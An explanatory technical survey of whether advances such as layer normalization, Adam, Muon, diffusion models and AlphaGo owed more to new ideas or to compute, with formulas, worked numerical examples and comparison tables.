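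In *Layer Normalization* (2016), Ba, Kiros and Hinton removed the dependence on the rest of the batch by computing the mean and variance over all the values that belong to one token. The calculation is the same in training and in use, and it suits recurrent networks, for which batch normalization has no obvious form. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich simplified it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). They suspected that layer normalization helps because it fixes the scale of the values, and that subtracting the mean matters little. RMSNorm therefore skips the subtraction and divides each value by the root mean square, √((1/C) Σx²), where C is the number of values per token.

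| Method | Which values it compares | Result for 2, 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One feature over all examples in the batch | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Layer normalization | All features of one token | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| RMSNorm | All features of one token | 0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46 |

Layer normalization became the standard in Transformers, but RMSNorm has replaced it in many language models, including LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) says RMSNorm is preferred in large runs because it takes slightly less computation. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The RMSNorm layers took 8.3 of the 42.6 seconds needed for 100 training passes, almost a fifth, although they do only a tiny share of the arithmetic.

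Neither method needed new hardware or data. Ba and colleagues tested layer normalization mostly on recurrent networks with existing benchmarks, and a computer that can run such a network can also normalize it. Layer normalization arguably suits older machines better than batch normalization does, because it works with a batch size of one.

### Networks that do without normalization

Brock and colleagues, at DeepMind, set out to match batch-normalized image classifiers without normalization. They began with a list of what batch normalization does: it shrinks the output of residual blocks, keeps the average signal at zero, adds a little noise that limits overfitting, and permits large batches. Then they replaced the effects separately. In their "normalizer-free" networks, each block computes

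h_next = h + α·f(h/β),

where h is the signal, β its expected size, which they work out in advance, and α a small constant such as 0.2. The signal therefore grows by a predictable amount per block. Standardizing the weights of each layer keeps the average at zero, and ordinary methods against overfitting supply the rest.

Earlier networks without normalization matched normalized ones at 1,024 images per batch but did worse at 4,096 and above. Brock and colleagues solved this with adaptive gradient clipping, which limits the length of each unit's gradient to a fixed fraction of the length of its weight vector. With a limit of 1%, a unit whose weight vector has length 2 gets a gradient of length 0.02 at most. Their best network reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data, and a smaller one matched the leading EfficientNet while training 8.7 times faster.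 Most of that speed-up can't come from leaving out normalization. EfficientNet's designers had minimized its operation count, which does not translate into speed on real chips, while Brock and colleagues designed for training time.

Transformers seem to need even less. Zhu and colleagues, whose team includes Kaiming He, plotted what layer normalization does to its inputs in trained networks and found S-shaped curves. It passes on about 99% of the values almost in proportion and squashes the few extreme ones. They replaced each normalization layer with

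DyT(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β,

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and training sets α, β and γ. The formula computes no statistics. They trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The training loss equalled that of RMSNorm in the two larger models and was 0.01 higher in the two smaller ones, and average scores on 15 tests were identical. Training took 8% less time. When they took out the squashing and kept only the learned scale, the image models they tried it on diverged.

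DyT still needed some tuning. Language models needed a good starting value for α, which Zhu and colleagues searched for with runs of 30 billion tokens at each model size. The best values fell as the models grew wider. DyT also did badly as a direct substitute for batch normalization in classic residual networks. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that another S-shaped function, found through a large-scale search, beats layer normalization, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences.

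Normalization was therefore not strictly necessary, but some control of scale apparently was, since every successful substitute provides it. The substitutes required further ideas and came years later, from people who could study normalized networks and copy their useful effects. In 2015 the alternative to batch normalization was careful initialization and a low learning rate. Even in 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that an image Transformer reached only 77.2% with Fixup initialization, compared with 82.3% with layer normalization.

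### How Adam works

Normalization controls the size of the signal. Adam controls the size of the steps. In plain gradient descent, a parameter with a large gradient moves far and one with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give each parameter its own step size, from two running averages. At step t, with gradient g, each parameter w changes as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

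v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here m is the average of recent gradients and v is the average of their squares. Both start at zero, so they would be too small at first without the correction in the third line. Kingma and Ba recommend η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

The first step for two parameters with very different gradients shows the effect.

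| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 100 | 0.01 |
| m = 0.1 × g | 10 | 0.001 |
| v = 0.001 × g² | 10 | 0.0000001 |
| Corrected m̂ | 100 | 0.01 |
| √v̂ | 100 | 0.01 |
| Adam's step, 0.001 × m̂/√v̂ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Plain gradient descent with the same η | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The size of the gradient cancels out, and both parameters move by about the learning rate. In later steps, Adam moves a parameter less when its gradients conflict than when they agree. If the gradient of A is −100 at the second step, the two gradients nearly cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, and the step is only about 5% of the learning rate.

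Every part of Adam except the correction is older. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, goes back to the 1960s. AdaGrad (2011) divided each gradient by the root of the sum of all its past squares, which gives rarely active parameters relatively larger steps but makes the steps shrink throughout training. RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton presented in an online course in 2012, replaced the sum with a running average. Adam combines RMSProp with momentum and corrects for the averages starting at zero. Without the correction, the first step in the table would be about three times as long, and with β₂ = 0.9999 it would be ten times as long. Kingma and Ba showed that training becomes unstable in such cases.

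Their experiments were small: logistic regression on MNIST and on IMDB film reviews, a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't name the chips, but any machine that could train the networks could have used Adam, which stores two extra numbers per parameter and needs about a dozen extra operations per parameter at each step. For the MNIST network, with 1.8 million parameters and 128 images per batch, those operations are less than 2% of the work of computing the gradient.

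On CIFAR-10, Adam was only marginally better than gradient descent with momentum, but it also saved labour by adjusting the step size for each layer, a task people had often done by hand. Kingma and Ba stress that its settings usually need little tuning, although they searched over a dense grid of settings for every method they compared.

### Why Adam helps language models

Until about 2018, researchers mostly preferred gradient descent with momentum, which was known to give better accuracy on new data, and used Adam for quick comparisons, according to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025). Adam took over with language models built on Transformers, because they trained very badly without it.

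One reason may be that some words are far rarer than others. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) explain the effect with a simplified model in which each word has its own parameter, whose gradient is proportional to the word's frequency. Suppose one word makes up 10% of the text and another 0.01%. A learning rate of 10 fits the common word in one step, and a much higher rate would make its parameter unstable. At a rate of 10, the rare word's error shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so 37% of it remains after a thousand steps. Adam cancels out the frequency, just as it cancelled the factor of 10,000 in the table. Rare words together make up much of any text, so learning them slowly raises the average loss.

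Kunstner and colleagues also tested this on images. They took MNIST, where Adam and gradient descent both bring the loss to zero, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping a barcode on existing digits. Gradient descent then learned almost nothing about the new classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both halves. The results were similar for a residual network on ImageNet when they made some classes much rarer than others. They don't claim that rare classes fully explain Adam's advantage.

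Srećković and colleagues studied when gradient descent works for language models. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens at several batch sizes, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both gradient descent and Adam. Gradient descent with momentum came close to Adam with 64 sequences per batch but was much worse with 1,024. In longer runs with very small batches, it beat Adam. One of these runs trained a model with a billion parameters for five days at 16 sequences per batch, the most that fit on their GPU. Rare words were just as rare in these runs, so rarity alone can't explain why gradient descent does worse with larger batches.

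A likely explanation is that Adam benefits more than plain gradient descent when larger batches reduce noise. If a parameter's true gradient is a tenth as large as the random variation between examples, a single example gives the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 examples gives it 84% of the time. In that case, a method that moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign, as Adam roughly does, makes about 8.6 times as much progress per step with the larger batch. Plain gradient descent makes the same average progress with either, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. At a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch means fewer steps: about 2,500 at 1,024 sequences against 40,000 at 64. Adam's greater progress per step makes up for the lost steps, but gradient descent has no such gain and falls behind.

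Measured in FLOP against well-tuned gradient descent with small batches, Adam's compute-equivalent gain in these experiments is about 1. But small batches can't keep thousands of chips busy at once, and a large model takes too long to train if it needs hundreds of thousands of sequential steps. Adam lets developers spread the same computation over many chips and finish sooner, which would have been little use to someone with one GPU in 2014. Much of Adam's present value therefore depends on new hardware, although the method did not. On a single GPU, most of its remaining advantage is that it needs less tuning, since gradient descent matched it only after a careful search for the momentum and learning rate.

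### AlgoPerf and Muon

Researchers have proposed many successors to Adam, but most were hard to judge because their inventors had tuned the new method more carefully than the old one. The organisation MLCommons created the AlgoPerf benchmark to test such methods more fairly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes how each optimizer trains several realistic networks on the same fixed hardware and is scored on how long it takes to reach a set result. The rules also limit or forbid tuning for individual tasks.

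The first competition had two winners. Distributed Shampoo, which rescales each layer's matrix of weights as a whole, won where the rules allowed limited tuning and trained 28% faster than the baseline. A version of Adam that needs no learning-rate schedule won where they allowed no tuning and trained 8% faster. Ten years after Adam, a fair comparison on fixed hardware found gains well short of a factor of two. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five different submissions were best on at least one of the eight main tasks, and that results depended strongly on how the rules treated tuning.

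Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, has spread faster than any other successor. Like Shampoo, it treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as momentum does, and changes that matrix so that all its directions have equal strength. Suppose that the average for a layer with four weights is

[1.01 0.99; 0.99 1.01].

This matrix has a strong direction of strength 2, in which both inputs rise together, and a weak direction of strength 0.02, in which they differ. Adam's first step would make all four entries equal in size, which would erase the weak direction. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to turn the matrix into [1 0; 0 1], in which both directions have strength 1. In the simplest version, each round replaces a strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster formula of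 the same type.

Jordan's group introduced Muon in speed contests on existing data and ordinary GPUs. It cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, and made training a small language model 1.35 times as fast. Muon relies on matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best, and nothing in the method would have prevented its use years earlier. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a modified Muon. Srećković and colleagues note that most Muon implementations still use AdamW for the normalization layers, the word embeddings and the output layer.

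Two comparisons from October 2026 support part of the claim. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* compares 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with different optimizers. When the models were pretrained on eight times the amount of text that a standard scaling law recommends, then fine-tuned the same way with AdamW, the one pretrained with Muon solved 30.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and the one pretrained with AdamW solved 27.8%. On a set of short programming tasks, they scored 33.3% and 27.0%, respectively. With only the recommended amount of text, the gaps shrank to one or two points, not much more than the variation between runs.

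*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image Transformers, starting both optimizers from the same weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. On equal training time, it did better on images but worse on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. That share should fall in large runs, since the time Muon's matrix multiplications take depends on layer size and not on batch size. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. One randomly chosen configuration fell short of the best result by an average of 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW, so tuning uses up part of the compute that Muon saves.

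## Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators now work this way. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015, but for five years nobody showed that it could make images as good as those of rival methods. The idea may have had to wait for faster chips, which we can check using the training times published in 2020.

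### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts by spoiling images. The software scales every colour value to a number between −1 and 1 and mixes it with random noise from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a little more at each step. After t steps, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where x_0 is the original image, ε the noise and a_t the share of the image's variance that is left. If a quarter of the variance is left, the image has a weight of √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise a weight of √0.75 = 0.87. A colour value of 0.6 with a noise value of −1 then becomes 0.3 − 0.87 = −0.57. The formula leads straight to any step, so training never has to run through the earlier ones.

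For each training example, the computer picks a random image, a random step and random noise, and mixes the image and noise in proportions set by the step. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and the true noise.

Generation reverses the noising process. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) starts from pure noise and takes 1,000 steps. The network predicts the noise in the sample, and the procedure subtracts a small part of that prediction, rescales the result, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. At step 368, where a quarter of the data's variance is left, it subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise.

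In principle, solving the formula for x_0 gives an estimate of the finished image from a single prediction. In the example above, predicting −0.9 instead of −1 would give a colour value of 0.43 instead of 0.6, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes 0.17 in the image. At step 1,000 the image has a weight of only 0.006, and the same error would grow about 160-fold. Small steps let the network correct its early estimates many times. Ho and colleagues saw the large features of an image appear first and the details last.

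Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the late 2010s, need only one pass to generate an image. Ian Goodfellow's group introduced them in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generator network turns random numbers into an image and learns to fool a discriminator network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. For an image x, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_gen(x)), where p_data(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. Once the generator matches the data, this is ½ for every image.

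The two networks in a GAN train against each other, so each one's objective changes as the other learns. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) notes that this training often collapses without carefully chosen settings, and that GANs capture less of the variety in their data than other methods do. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the training program added to an image, and this target does not change as the model learns.

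### From 2015 to 2020

The idea behind diffusion models came from statistical physics, which describes how ordered states become disordered. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, used up to 1,000 diffusion steps on images and trained on small data sets: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, photographs of bark and artificial pictures of overlapping circles. They didn't report their hardware or training time.

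"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" (2015) evaluated its diffusion models mainly by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to unseen images. On MNIST, its model scored 317 bits, compared with 325 for the 2014 adversarial network and 349 for a perfect model. It also set a record on images of overlapping circles. The method was therefore close to its rivals on likelihood, then the standard measure, but its CIFAR-10 samples did not establish it as an image generator.

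In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) derived a similar method differently. They trained a network to estimate the "score", the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable, at several levels of noise. To generate an image, their procedure follows these directions from high noise to low. The score of a noisy image is −ε/√(1 − a_t), averaged over the noise that could have produced it, so a network that predicts the noise also predicts the score.

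Song and Ermon's model set a record Inception score on CIFAR-10. This score is higher when a classifier recognises the generated images with confidence and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the more common measure today, compares the features that an Inception classifier finds in generated and real images, and lower is better. The model's FID was 25.32.

One year later, Ho and colleagues lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of a leading GAN of that year. Their model had 35.7 million parameters and trained for 10.6 hours on a Google TPU v3-8, which they describe as similar to eight Nvidia V100 GPUs.

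Diffusion had caught up with GANs on small images, but its results were weaker on larger ones. The larger images were 256 × 256 pixels and came from LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. The standard bedroom model took nearly 13 days to train on the same machine and reached an FID of 6.36, while StyleGAN, a leading GAN, had 2.65. For cats, the scores were 19.75 and 8.53.

### What changed between 2015 and 2020

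Ho and colleagues tested the loss most directly. The 2015 method minimized a bound on the number of bits needed to encode the images, which follows from probability theory. The bound turns out to be the noise-prediction loss with a different weight for each step,

weight_t = β_t / (2(1 − β_t)(1 − a_t)),

where β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the weights are as follows.

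| Step | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Weight of the step in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.010 |
| 368 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The variational objective for training diffusion models weights step 10, where the noise is nearly invisible, about fifteen times as heavily as step 368, where the network must recover the image's content. Ho and colleagues weighted every step equally, which improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17 with the same network and data. Under the original weights, predicting the noise gave almost the same FID as predicting the slightly cleaner image (13.51 against 13.22). With equal weights, only noise prediction trained stably.

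The equal weights made the model slightly worse at encoding images, at 3.75 bits per colour value instead of 3.70. Anyone who judged diffusion models by likelihood, as people did in 2015, would have preferred the version with the worse pictures. This may partly explain why the method drew little attention.

The network had also improved. The 2015 version shrank the image to several sizes, applied filters to each and added up the results. Ho's group used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of the same size. They built it from residual blocks with a form of normalization and trained it with Adam, so this advance depended on the earlier ones.

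"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" did not test the new loss on the 2015 network, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the U-Net. Song and Ermon's loss already weighted the noise levels in a similar way, but their model, which used another network and sampling procedure, had an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. The U-Net scored 13.51 with the old weights and 3.17 with the new ones. Dhariwal and Nichol later improved the network further. Changes such as more attention layers lowered the FID on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels from 13.21 to 10.21 after 1.2 million training steps.

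Compute probably did not hold the method back on small images. The CIFAR-10 run processed about 102 million images. If the network needs about 6 billion multiply-adds per image, training took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half the estimate for the 152-layer residual network of 2015. Eight chips that each sustain 10¹² operations a second would finish in under a week. The data was also available, since Sohl-Dickstein's group had already trained on CIFAR-10.

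Finding the right settings also seems to have taken little compute. Ho and colleagues did most of their search on CIFAR-10, where a full run takes less than half a day, and then used the same settings for larger images. They compared three noise schedules and four dropout rates but did not test other batch sizes. They did not report the total number of runs. Hardware mattered more at 256 × 256 pixels, where training took 13 days on eight V100s and would have taken several months on slower chips.

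### Compute compared with adversarial networks

Dhariwal and Nichol, of OpenAI, compared the training compute of diffusion models with that of StyleGAN2 and BigGAN-deep, two of the best adversarial networks. They measured it in V100-days, the work one V100 GPU does in a day. At the two larger ImageNet sizes, the diffusion models in the table generate a small image and then enlarge it with a second diffusion model.

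| Images | Adversarial network: V100-days, FID | Diffusion, short run | Diffusion, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN horses, 256 × 256 | 130, 3.84 | 116, 2.57 | – |
| LSUN cats, 256 × 256 | 115, 7.25 | 92, 5.57 | – |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 64–128, 6.02 | 63, 5.67 | 530, 3.09 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 128–256, 6.95 | 126, 4.93 | 359, 3.85 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 256–512, 8.43 | 198, 7.59 | 1,914, 3.85 |

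With the same compute or less, diffusion models had better FID on all five tasks. The margins on ImageNet are uncertain because the BigGAN compute figures are converted from its developers' rough estimates for Google's chips. GAN results depend heavily on tuning, and many variants performed about equally once researchers retuned them all. In the longer runs, diffusion models also kept improving with several times more compute, so the method fits both Sutton's lesson about compute and the case for new ideas.

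The ImageNet results also depended on classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images and, at every generation step, used it to shift the image in the direction that made the desired label more likely. Guidance lowered the FID of their 256 × 256 model from 10.94, which was worse than BigGAN-deep's, to 4.59.

A guided model reached an FID of 7.95 after a quarter of the training steps, beating the fully trained unguided model. Training it took about 277 V100-days, including the classifier, compared with 916 for the unguided model, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3. However, guidance reduces variety. Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.63 to 0.52, though BigGAN-deep had only 0.28.

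The comparison changes when it includes the compute used to generate images. An adversarial network makes an image in one pass, while Dhariwal and Nichol's models take between 25 and 1,000. Their 256 × 256 model trained on about 507 million examples, and a training pass takes about three times the compute of a generating pass. At 250 passes per image, sampling would therefore use as much compute as training after about six million images, a number that a popular product can pass quickly.

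With only 25 passes, the guided model's FID worsened from 4.59 to 5.44, which was still better than BigGAN-deep's. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a later diffusion model, DiT, performed about as well as the adversarial StyleGAN-XL. DiT was less efficient, though, with 675 million parameters to StyleGAN-XL's 166 million, and diffusion models usually took longer to generate an image.

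### Latent diffusion and text-to-image products

Much of the computation in a diffusion model that works on pixels goes to details that nobody can see. In 2020, Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits in their CIFAR-10 model's encoding described imperceptible differences.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels.

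1. An encoder network shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, the latent. In Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colours becomes a grid of 64 × 64 with four values each. That is 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, or 48 times fewer.
2. A diffusion model learns to generate latents, with the same noise-prediction loss as before.
3. A decoder network turns the finished latent into an image in a single pass.

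Developers train the encoder and decoder once and can reuse them for many diffusion models. Part of the loss used to train the encoder and decoder comes from a discriminator, a component taken from adversarial networks, which keeps the decoded images sharp.

The latent model reduced training compute by a factor similar to the gain from guidance. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, it took 271 V100-days to train and had an FID of 10.56 without guidance, while Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel model took 916 V100-days and had an FID of 10.94. The reduction was about 3.4-fold, excluding the encoder and decoder, and required no new chips or images. Rombach's group, at two German universities, presented the method as a way for people with limited resources to train such models.

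Unlike the diffusion method itself, text-to-image products needed data and hardware on a large scale. Rombach and colleagues added layers that let an encoded caption steer the generation, but a model has to learn what captions mean from examples. Stable Diffusion's developers took its training data from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. They trained it on 256 A100 GPUs for about 150,000 GPU-hours, some 1,800 times as many as Ho's CIFAR-10 run, and on faster chips. Using latents still mattered, since a 3.4-fold gain at that scale would save about 360,000 GPU-hours.

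### Generating in one or a few steps

The main remaining weakness was that sampling took many passes. Dhariwal and Nichol had pointed to attempts to train a second model to reproduce the whole process in one step, but these did not yet match adversarial networks. In 2023 Yang Song and colleagues at OpenAI introduced consistency models, which learn to jump from any point on the path between noise and image straight to the image. They achieved an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 with one pass and 2.93 with two.

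MeanFlow, a 2025 method from Zhengyang Geng, Kaiming He and colleagues, can generate an image in one step because its network is trained to predict the average velocity along the path to the image. An ordinary diffusion model predicts the velocity at the current point, and because the path is curved, a single step at that velocity misses the image. For example, suppose a value follows the path z = t² from 1 (at t = 1) to 0 (at t = 0). Its speed at the start is 2, so a single step at that speed would end at −1. Its average speed is 1, so a single step at the average speed ends exactly at 0.

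On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, MeanFlow had an FID of 3.43 with one pass. DiT had reached 2.27 with 500 passes, two for each of its 250 steps. In 2026 a group that again included Kaiming He reported 1.54 with one pass, using a related method called drifting, which does the gradual refinement during training instead of generation. These models work on latents and use existing data. On this benchmark, the compute needed to generate an image fell by a factor of several hundred in about three years, although FID is an imperfect measure and text-to-image models have a harder task.

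### Diffusion for text

Text diffusion models usually hide words instead of adding Gaussian noise, because a word can't change slightly the way a colour value can. During training, the computer replaces a random share of the tokens with a blank, and the network predicts the missing ones. Generation starts with all tokens blank and fills in several at each pass. This could make it faster than an ordinary language model, which writes one token per pass.

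Diffusion models have been applied to sequences of symbols since the method was introduced. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 20 binary digits with a 1 in every fifth place, and it learned the pattern almost perfectly. Ho and colleagues pointed out that ordinary left-to-right generation is a special case of diffusion in which the noise hides one position at a time in a fixed order.

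Large diffusion language models appeared in 2025. LLaDA, from a group in China, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens using about 130,000 GPU-hours. It scored 65.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, about the same as Meta's LLaMA 3 model of the same size, which scored 65.4% after training on about 15 trillion tokens. The two models trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't establish that diffusion uses data better.

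The American company Inception Labs reported that its small coding model, Mercury, writes 1,109 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, and that its models are up to ten times as fast as rivals built for speed. At the end of 2025, the Chinese company Ant Group described a diffusion language model with 100 billion parameters. Its developers converted it from an ordinary language model, so it also depended on the compute used to train that model.

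## AlphaGo's combination of search and neural networks

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional in the full game without a handicap. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks trained on Go, both of which had existed for years. DeepMind rated the playing strength of almost every combination of AlphaGo's parts on one machine, and later programs ran the method with far more compute and then with far less. These comparisons make Go one of the better cases for separating the effect of an idea from the effect of compute.

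### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of it wins. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula. This approach had not worked in Go, where it is hard to tell from the board who is ahead.

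Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs have used since 2006, scores a position by finishing the game many times with quick, partly random moves. The average result of these games, called rollouts, estimates who is winning.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it picks a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
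2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Evaluation.** It plays a rollout from there and records the winner.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the average of every move on the path.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. By 2015 the best programs also used simple formulas, trained on human games, to focus on plausible moves, and they played like strong amateurs.

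### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo changed the selection and evaluation steps of Monte Carlo tree search. Given a board position, its policy network assigns a probability to every legal move, and its value network outputs a number from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the rule for selection. At each position the program chooses the move a with the highest

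score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) its probability from the policy network, N(a) the number of those simulations and ΣN the total for all moves in the position. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Suppose that the program has run 100 simulations from a position, 79 through move A, 9 through move B and 12 through other moves.

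| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability P | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Simulations N | 79 | 9 |
| Average result Q | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Bonus, 5 × P × √100 / (1 + N) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A has done better so far, but the program tries B next because it has looked at B so little. If B keeps averaging −0.05, its score drops below A's after three more simulations and the search returns to A. If the policy network had given B a probability of only 0.01, B's score would be 0 and the program would have stayed with A. In this way, the policy network reduces 250 possible moves to a handful worth examining.

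In the evaluation step, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. If the network gives 0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the new position is valued at (0.3 − 1)/2 = −0.35. The rollout reaches a real final score, but its moves are poor because each is chosen in about two millionths of a second. The value network only estimates the outcome, but it was almost as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by a strong policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

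### Training data and hardware

AlphaGo learned partly from existing records of human games and partly from games it played against itself.

| Part | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server | 50 GPUs, about 3 weeks |
| Stronger policy network | 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions | 50 GPUs, 1 day |
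| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 50 GPUs, 1 week |

When DeepMind trained the value network on records of human games, the network memorised the outcomes, and its error was 0.37 on new positions against 0.19 on the training positions. DeepMind then used compute to generate 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. This made the errors almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions.

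The stronger policy network only helped to produce those games. The network trained on human moves worked better in the search itself, which Silver and colleagues attributed to people considering a wider range of good moves.

The three training runs add up to about 1,450 GPU-days, or four GPU-years. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 38 times that of the 152-layer residual network of the same year. Fifty chips that each sustain 10¹² operations a second would need about three months, so a well-funded laboratory could probably have trained AlphaGo a few years earlier. The method could not have come much earlier, because it relied on deep convolutional networks trained on GPUs, which took off in 2012. Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had used convolutional networks to imitate Go experts in 2008, but the best published accuracy at predicting expert moves before AlphaGo was 44.4%,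 compared with 57.0% for AlphaGo's policy network. A University of Alberta timeline dates DeepMind's first Go policy network to December 2014, ten months before the match.

During games, AlphaGo ran on either a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs or a distributed system with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The distributed version played Fan Hui.

### What each part added

Silver and colleagues rated the versions on the Elo scale, in which a player d points ahead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. A 200-point lead means winning 76% of games, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. Every version in the table ran on the single machine with five seconds per move.

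| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Adding the policy network to the rollouts gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433, a little less than the sum of the separate gains. Each component on its own was more than 1,200 points weaker than the full system.

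These ratings come closest to measuring the effect of the combination on fixed hardware, but only the networks could use the GPUs. The rollouts-only version left all eight idle, so part of the networks' contribution was a way to use those chips for Go.

The strongest rival programs ran on similar machines but without GPUs. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 on 32 CPUs, Zen 1,888 on 8 CPUs, and the open-source Pachi 1,298 on 16 CPUs. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

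Extra hardware improved AlphaGo much less than the change of method did. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, raised its rating from 2,890 to 3,140. In a separate test with two seconds per move, AlphaGo with a single GPU was still rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone.

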